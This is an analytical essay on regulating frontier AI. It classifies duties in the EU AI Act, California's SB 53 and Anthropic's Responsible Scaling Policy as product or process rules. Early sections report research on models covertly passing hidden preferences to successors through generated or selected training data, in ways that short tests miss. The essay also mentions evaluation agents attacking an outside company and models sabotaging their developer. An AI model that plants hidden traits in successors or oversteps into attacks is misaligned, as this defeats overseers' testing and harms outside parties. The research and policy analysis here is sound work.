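Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They worked with adapters, small sets of extra numbers added to weights that stay fixed. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can push each block of weights in. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standing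 instruction as the training, up from 8.9 per cent before training. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9 per cent. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion that adapters cause the effect. When they tuned the training step size separately for each rank, transfer weakened as rank increased. A student trained on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats named cats 87 per cent of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3 per cent of the time with full retraining. But full retraining could also transfer the preference if the student was trained on far more data, and so could high-rank adapters under a penalty that kept their changes small. The researchers attribute the effect to anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its training data.

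The later paper is more convincing because it explains the earlier result and reproduces the effect without low-rank adapters. It is also less reassuring for developers, who train on enormous amounts of data. But nobody has shown that the effect matters in a frontier model's full training, where data from one teacher is mixed with a lot of other data. The experiments used isolated preferences, and most of the detailed work used small models.

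The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, though weaker transfer also occurs between different bases. A developer that trains a new version from the same base as its current model is therefore more exposed than a rival that trains an unrelated model on that model's answers.

A model may pass on a preference even if it writes nothing. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that only selects from existing pairs of answers, in which human or machine judges have already preferred one answer, r⁺, to the other, r⁻. For a prompt p and a standing instruction s, such as one to love owls, it scores each pair by

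w = log[π(r⁺ | p, s) / π(r⁻ | p, s)] − log[π(r⁺ | p) / π(r⁻ | p)],

where π is the probability that the teacher gives to an answer. The score is high if the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. Suppose the teacher finds r⁺ twice as likely as r⁻ without the instruction and six times as likely with it. Then w is log 6 − log 2 = log 3, or about 1.1. If the ratio stays at two, w is 0, and the method drops the pair.

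A student model trained on the high-scoring pairs can acquire the preference, even though the teacher wrote none of them. These researchers deliberately chose pairs that would carry a bias. A grader with an unnoticed bias would presumably select for it less strongly, and how much of it would pass to the student is unknown.

Testing a student model can miss a preference it picked up from its teacher. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday replies, such as short stories. An ordinary customer would have no reason to think an owl in a story meant anything, and a regulator with a short list of direct questions might pass the model.

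Under the trace test, training material that the older model writes or selects is part of the new model's recipe. If one successor learns from a sound teacher and another from a flawed one, they are different versions, and their responses differ if the flaw passes on. A rule requiring developers to check a model before it teaches or grades another is therefore a product-related process rule, like a rule on the heat treatment of bridge steel. A rule limiting which employees may use the older model is still a pure process rule.

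If neither the data nor simple tests of the student model reveal the flaw, the developer needs records of which model wrote or graded each batch of training material. Keeping these records would not change the product, just as the brake-pad maker's records did not change its product. A company that found a flaw in one model could use them to identify the later models it might have affected.

### Where the law draws the line

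The European Union's AI Act does not state clearly whether it covers internal deployment, which Pistillo calls an open question. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that these duties should not apply to a company's own model used for "purely internal processes". This exemption applies only if the processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

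A model that tidies up meeting notes would probably qualify, but one that sorts job applications probably would not, because it affects applicants' rights. A developer whose model writes most of its code and helps to train what it sells would find it hard to argue that this work is inessential to its products. The first condition thus resembles an indirect trace test, since it depends on whether the internal work matters to what outsiders receive.

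Pistillo points to another sentence in the recital, which says that if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union. An internal coding agent in a developer's Dublin office could therefore bring the model under the Act, even if nobody outside the company had used it. But Pistillo concedes that "placing on the market" is an odd description of giving a tool to one's own staff. A recital can also only help interpret the articles, not override them.

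The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. A developer might claim this exemption for an AI that does AI research. Pistillo responds with an analogy to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the substance a year, from "product and process orientated" research, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant. By that analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it would be exempt, but an agent that improves the next commercial model would not. The analogy is reasonable, but it comes from a commentator, and a court might read "scientific" more broadly.

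The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before the company puts it into service or on the market. Agents that attack an outside company during an evaluation may therefore do so before the Act's ordinary duties begin. A developer that later sells a model that poses systemic risk must have managed those risks during development, but that requirement is little help if the model never reaches the market.

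California's SB 53 avoids most of these questions by explicitly covering internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. It must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Both duties apply whether or not the model is for sale and whether or not its work feeds into a product.

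California's clause depends on how bad the result could be. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the assessments need not consider it unless it could lead to something much worse. Europe's recital depends on what the internal work is for. A model that runs a company's internal security might therefore fall under California's clause but not Europe's recital, while an agent that writes slightly defective code for a product could fall under the recital but not the clause.

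Other laws may be worded broadly enough to cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the phrase "put into effect" in a Texas proposal could include it, though the paper does not recommend interpreting existing laws that broadly.

### Good or tool

The same practice can be a product attribute in one case and a process rule in another, so anyone classifying a practice needs to specify whether the model is being used as a good or as a tool. A model is a good when somebody outside the company receives it or its responses, whether or not they pay, and a tool when the company uses it in its own work.

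| Practice | Model as good | Model as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Product attribute | Process rule that protects the company and bystanders |
| Monitoring that can stop the model | Product attribute | Process rule |
| Limits on what the model can reach | Product attribute, if the developer sets them for customers | Process rule |
| Checking training material the model writes | Depends on whether the material goes to customers | Product-related process rule for the successor |

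If a developer gives a model only to its own legal department and never sells it, the model has no product attributes under the trace test, because nobody outside the company receives anything. Even its refusals are a workplace safeguard, like a guard on a saw that a factory built for its own use. A regulator that wants the model to refuse dangerous requests from staff needs a process rule, because a condition of sale would never apply.

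Suppose the developer also uses the model to grade the answers of another model that it sells. The first model's legal work remains internal, but its grades are part of how the other model is made, and a bias in them could reach customers who don't know that the grader exists. A rule on the grader's quality is then product-related with respect to the model on sale. The two labels do not conflict because they concern different products, the unsold grader and the model on sale.

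If the developer puts the first model on sale a year later, its refusal training becomes a product attribute that day, though the weights haven't changed. The definition still has the merit of not shifting while the product stays the same, because the model wasn't a product before the sale. Similarly, when a company sells a car that its staff have been driving, the brakes start to matter to the buyer as well.

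Sorting models by role becomes harder when models help design their successors over several generations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law would cover a model trained below that threshold if its design came from a model above it. They also ask whether it would matter if people contributed many of the ideas, or if the smaller model went on to design a third. They would avoid the problem by applying the law to the company, for instance once its yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount.

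This is a strong argument for applying a law to the whole company, and it suits the internal controls well. A duty to monitor agents can bind the company whichever models the agents descend from, and it would have continued to apply when OpenAI moved computing power from Astra to other models. Lawmakers would still have to decide what the duty requires. If a company-wide law required safeguards only on the models the company offers to customers, its staff could still run the same weights without them.

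## Sorting a developer's framework and California's law clause by clause

A text that binds a whole company can contain several kinds of duty. Some change what customers receive, some govern work inside the company, and some only require the company to disclose information to outsiders. Two such texts are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework the company wrote for itself, and California's SB 53, a state law for every frontier developer.

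### The current texts and the coding rule

The clauses sorted below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July.

The text of SB 53 used here comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a legal database's copy of the central section, shows no amendments as of May 2026.

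Federal law has not overridden SB 53 either. A December 2025 presidential order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. A White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed, but none of the three is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2 December 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

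The FRONTIER Act comes closest to overriding state law. As introduced in July, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of SB 53 concerns transparency and incidents. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not released its full text.

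The unit of the coding is one obligation, meaning something the developer must do, or undertakes to do, and could fail to do while keeping the rest of the text. Deadlines and lists of required contents count as part of the duty they belong to. Hopes, recommendations to the industry and duties of state agencies don't count. The trace test then decides, with the model version held fixed:

- An obligation is a product clause if following it changes the responses customers get.
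- It is a process clause if it governs how the developer makes, tests or guards its models, or how it runs itself.
- It is both if it has parts of each kind, or if the developer can meet it in either way.
- It is neither if it only requires the developer to inform outsiders, or to inform them truthfully.

### Anthropic's policy

The policy contains 33 obligations, counted by this rule. The table groups those that share a verdict and a reason. The Trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the company's directors.

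| What Anthropic undertakes to do | Number | Verdict | Reason | Would the harm test change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests about chemical and biological weapons; control who is exempt from the filters | 2 | Product | Responses change | No |
| Guard the weights; pay for ambitious security research | 2 | Process | Responses stay the same | Yes, to product |
| Attack its own safeguards and reward outsiders who break them; become better at this than those outsiders | 2 | Process | Only a later repair changes responses | Yes, to product |
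| Extend existing protections to novel weapons | 1 | Both | Covers filters and weight security | Yes, to product |
| Give policymakers advice on the worst threats | 1 | Neither | Informs officials | Yes, to product |
| Investigate risks; assess how Claude behaves; log all critical development work | 3 | Process | Testing and record-keeping | Yes, to both |
| Keep a Roadmap of safety goals | 1 | Process | Planning | Yes, to both |
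| Publish the Roadmap, regular Risk Reports, extra analyses of much stronger models, notice of redactions, and new versions of the policy | 5 | Neither | Informs the public | Yes, to both |
| Keep the protections a Risk Report describes, or report the change | 1 | Both | Covers filters and weight security | No |
| Collect internal criticism of each Risk Report; have two senior officers approve it; get the Board's and Trust's approval if the case relies on rivals' risks | 3 | Process | Settles who decides | Yes, to both |
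| Get outside review of certain Risk Reports; commission a yearly outside check on procedure; review itself | 3 | Process | Checks the company | Yes, to both |
| Keep a Responsible Scaling Officer; brief the Trust; show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees; have the Board approve policy changes | 4 | Process | Governance | Yes, to both |
| Let staff report breaches safely; never use contracts to silence safety concerns | 2 | Process | Treatment of staff | Yes, to both |
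| Delay models if clearly ahead; match careful rivals; try to adopt rivals' better protections | 3 | Both | Can change the product, the process or both | No |

Only two obligations are purely about the product. One requires filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Its newer filters are much harder to bypass, so Anthropic could weaken them considerably and still meet this requirement. The promise to keep the protections described in the latest Risk Report is more likely to constrain Anthropic, but it can satisfy that promise by reporting the change.

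The clauses on attacking safeguards show how process work can improve the product. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which rewards people for breaking its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October with an automated system, nearly three months ahead of its target date. Customers benefit when Anthropic retrains a filter on what the system found, not from the company reaching the goal itself.

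Several of the strongest clauses apply only once a model is "highly capable", which the policy defines by a threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

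The second way depends on facts about the company and its industry, which no one could learn by examining a model. This led Anthropic to make two seemingly conflicting statements in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing with the American securities regulator on the 10th, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner is right that both statements can be true. But the duty to get outside review covers models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, so a forecast about later models may not trigger it.

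The delay clause is a little wider, because it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". It still requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI has already reported an automated research intern, so Anthropic would struggle to produce that evidence.

Outside review started before the clause required it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one part of the August report. METR wrote it after seeing a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

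### California's law

SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The table leaves out the whistleblower rules, which would go in the process column.

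| What the developer must do | Number | Verdict | Reason | Would the harm test change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework on ten listed topics; review it yearly; keep the full text of redacted documents for five years | 3 | Process | Planning and records | Yes, to both |
| Implement the framework and comply with it | 1 | Both | Depends on what the developer wrote | No |
| Publish the framework; publish material changes with a justification within 30 days; explain redactions | 3 | Neither | Informs the public | Yes, to both |
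| Publish basic facts with each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | 1 | Neither | Informs the public | Yes, to product |
| Add summaries of the model's risk assessments | 1 | Neither | Informs the public | Yes, to both |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 1 | Neither | Informs officials | Yes, to process |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework | 2 | Neither | Keeps information honest | Yes, to both |
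| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; disclose imminent danger to life within 24 hours | 2 | Neither | Informs officials | Yes, to both |

No clause of SB 53 is purely a product rule, such as a requirement to use filters, refusals or access limits. A developer must describe how it applies "mitigations" to dangerous capabilities, and if it chooses filters, it must use them, because the law requires it to follow its own framework. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

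If each of the ten topics counted as a separate obligation, seven would be process clauses, including those on thresholds, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, internal governance and internal use. The other three could concern either the product or the process, so the product column would still be empty. Mitigations may be filters or locks, industry standards may cover products or processes, and a developer may respond to an incident by switching off a model.

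An earlier draft of the bill regulated more of the production process. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law that passed only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to report afterwards how far they were involved.

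SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, but this mostly doesn't turn Anthropic's voluntary policy into law. Anthropic says in a footnote to the policy that it addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. Critics think the separate document is weaker. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the complaint of Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that this "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

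The prohibition on false statements is broader than the duty to comply. It covers anything a developer says, in any document or setting, about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading claim in an Anthropic Risk Report could therefore break California law even if the report is voluntary.

### How the counts move

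| | Product | Process | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, trace test | 2 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Anthropic's policy, harm test | 8 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 33 |
| SB 53, trace test | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| SB 53, harm test | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 14 |

The harm test changes 40 of the 47 verdicts, and 37 of the 47 end up as "both". This is expected, because both texts are about catastrophe at any stage. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". An officer who approves risk decisions, or a rule against lying about them, guards against risks from all four.

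The test is more informative for the few clauses with a definite target. It moves weight security to the product side, because a thief does harm by using the model, and it moves the summaries of internal use to the process side.

Under the buyer-check test, customers could read everything the two texts make public but verify little of it. Under the split test, a framework on a public website is harder to confine to one market than anything else in either text.

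Other coders would get somewhat different totals. Splitting the ten topics would add ten obligations to SB 53. Treating documents released with a model as part of the product, like a car's window sticker, would make SB 53's two reporting duties for new models product rules, and perhaps Anthropic's extra analyses too. The promise to keep a protection or report its removal could count as "neither", because a report alone satisfies it. None of these choices would make either text mainly a set of product rules.

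### The older line between deployment and security

Anthropic used to make a similar distinction. From October 2024, if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, its safeguards had to meet separate deployment and security standards. The company called its third level of protection ASL-3 and published plans for both the deployment and security standards at that level.

The security half of the framework fits the production-process category almost perfectly, because none of its controls would change the model's answers. Anthropic listed 17 groups of these controls, from approving every program on staff computers to planting fake model weights that would expose an intruder.

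The deployment half is mostly about the product. Its four layers were access controls, filters that act during a conversation, slower monitoring, and a procedure for finding and repairing jailbreaks. The first two are product attributes. Monitoring is a product attribute only where it can stop an account or a response, and the search for jailbreaks is process work that ends in a product change. The deployment standard also covered internal use, requiring access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive attacks required for a general release. These internal controls are process rules when staff use the model as a tool.

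Many process rules also fell outside both standards. Evaluations determined when the standards applied, and governance rules set who judged the results. For automated research, the danger was that a model would sabotage its own developer, and Anthropic noted in 2025 that this risk generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. The policy therefore required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Someone who read "security standard" as "process rules" would have missed most of the governance clauses in the table.

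Version 3 keeps the ASL labels only for protections already in place. For future models, it recommends that developers across the industry make a single argument that neither the product nor stolen weights would make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Because that argument covers both a product route and a process route to the same harm, a developer could no longer address one and postpone the other.

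The rewrite also made the firmest promises, those on delaying development, depend on what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which is close to Scharpf's argument about competitiveness. The clauses on filters and present weight security have no such condition. Pausing would make a developer fall behind its rivals, while securing its weights costs money. The pattern supports Scharpf only in part, because it comes from one company's policy and because weight security, a process rule, is unconditional.

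### Clauses that fit neither column

Sixteen obligations, about a third of the total, govern information without changing the model or how the company works on it. Twelve concern what the public learns, and four concern facts or advice sent to officials.

Buyers may never see what officials receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary of incidents each year. A hospital choosing between two models couldn't tell from the summary which developer had an incident.

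These clauses also work differently across borders. A developer that publishes a framework for California also makes it available in Brazil at no extra cost, although Brazil has no power to enforce it. The California effect, which depends on the cost of making several versions of a product, applies only weakly to a document, and so does the worry about foreign rivals with lower costs.

Two other categories might hold these clauses better than "neither" does.

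Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. Much of what the developer's framework and SB 53 require already applies to the company. The required officer, board, framework and rule against silencing staff each exist once, however many models the company sells, and they stay in place when a new model replaces an old one. SB 53 also leans toward regulating the company by using revenue to decide who must publish a framework.

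Six of the ten SB 53 clauses in the "neither" column fit the category because they concern the company. They cover the framework, its amendments, the redactions, the summaries of internal use and the two bans on false statements. The other four concern particular models. A developer must provide a transparency report each time it releases or substantially modifies a model, and an incident report when something goes wrong with one. A company-wide law could also contain these duties, but the category wouldn't explain them.

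Regulating the company also settles only who must obey, so an entity-based law can be full of product rules.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described the other category, management-based regulation, in 2003. They divided a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A government can require a particular technology at the acting stage, or limit the output, such as by setting a maximum level of smoke. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. American food safety rules, for example, require processors to find and control the points where contamination could enter. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach most useful where firms differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure the output.

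Both conditions hold for frontier AI, since developers use different methods and no one can yet measure how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe. The category also explains the most peculiar clause in SB 53, the duty to "write, implement, comply with" a framework whose contents the developer chooses. Under the product/process distinction, that clause can only be classified as both. Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports look like the same kind of regulation, except that the company imposes it on itself.

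The weakness of management-based rules is that the firm sets its own standard. Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments in most frameworks, and a vague plan is easy to comply with. A developer can also lower its standard, and although SB 53 requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, no official has to accept the justification.

Incident reports and the ban on false statements don't fit this category well either. A developer must report an incident whether or not its plan was good, and the duty not to mislead involves no planning. The category also doesn't cover all the laws that developers now propose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Risk assessments are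 management-based, but a speed limit directly restricts production, more like a cap on a factory's hours.

Management-based regulation is the better of the two categories for the framework clauses, and a plain category of information duties works as well as either for the rest. Neither replaces the distinction between product and process, because neither shows what a company's plan will change. Suppose two developers comply fully with SB 53, and so with the same management-based rule. One promises in its framework to put a strong filter on biology questions. That filter is part of the product it sells, and the company could switch it off for customers abroad if its framework allowed that. The other promises better protection for its model weights, which changes nothing customers receive but makes all of them safer from the theft of those weights. If the Canadian government hoped to rely on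 California's law, it would have to read both frameworks and sort their contents into product and process.

A government can also make process rules a condition of selling in its market, which makes them look like product rules. The clearest example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories whose models pose systemic risk commit to write a framework, protect the weights, assign responsibility for risk inside the company, and report to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for any such model on the European market. Protecting the weights is therefore a condition of selling in Europe, even though it doesn't change the responses customers get, just as the American ban on certain shrimp imports didn't change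 the shrimp that were let in. The condition gives Europe leverage over foreign developers that a purely domestic process rule would lack. But neither customs officers nor customers can check compliance by examining the product, so the AI Office has to rely on the developer's documents or send inspectors.
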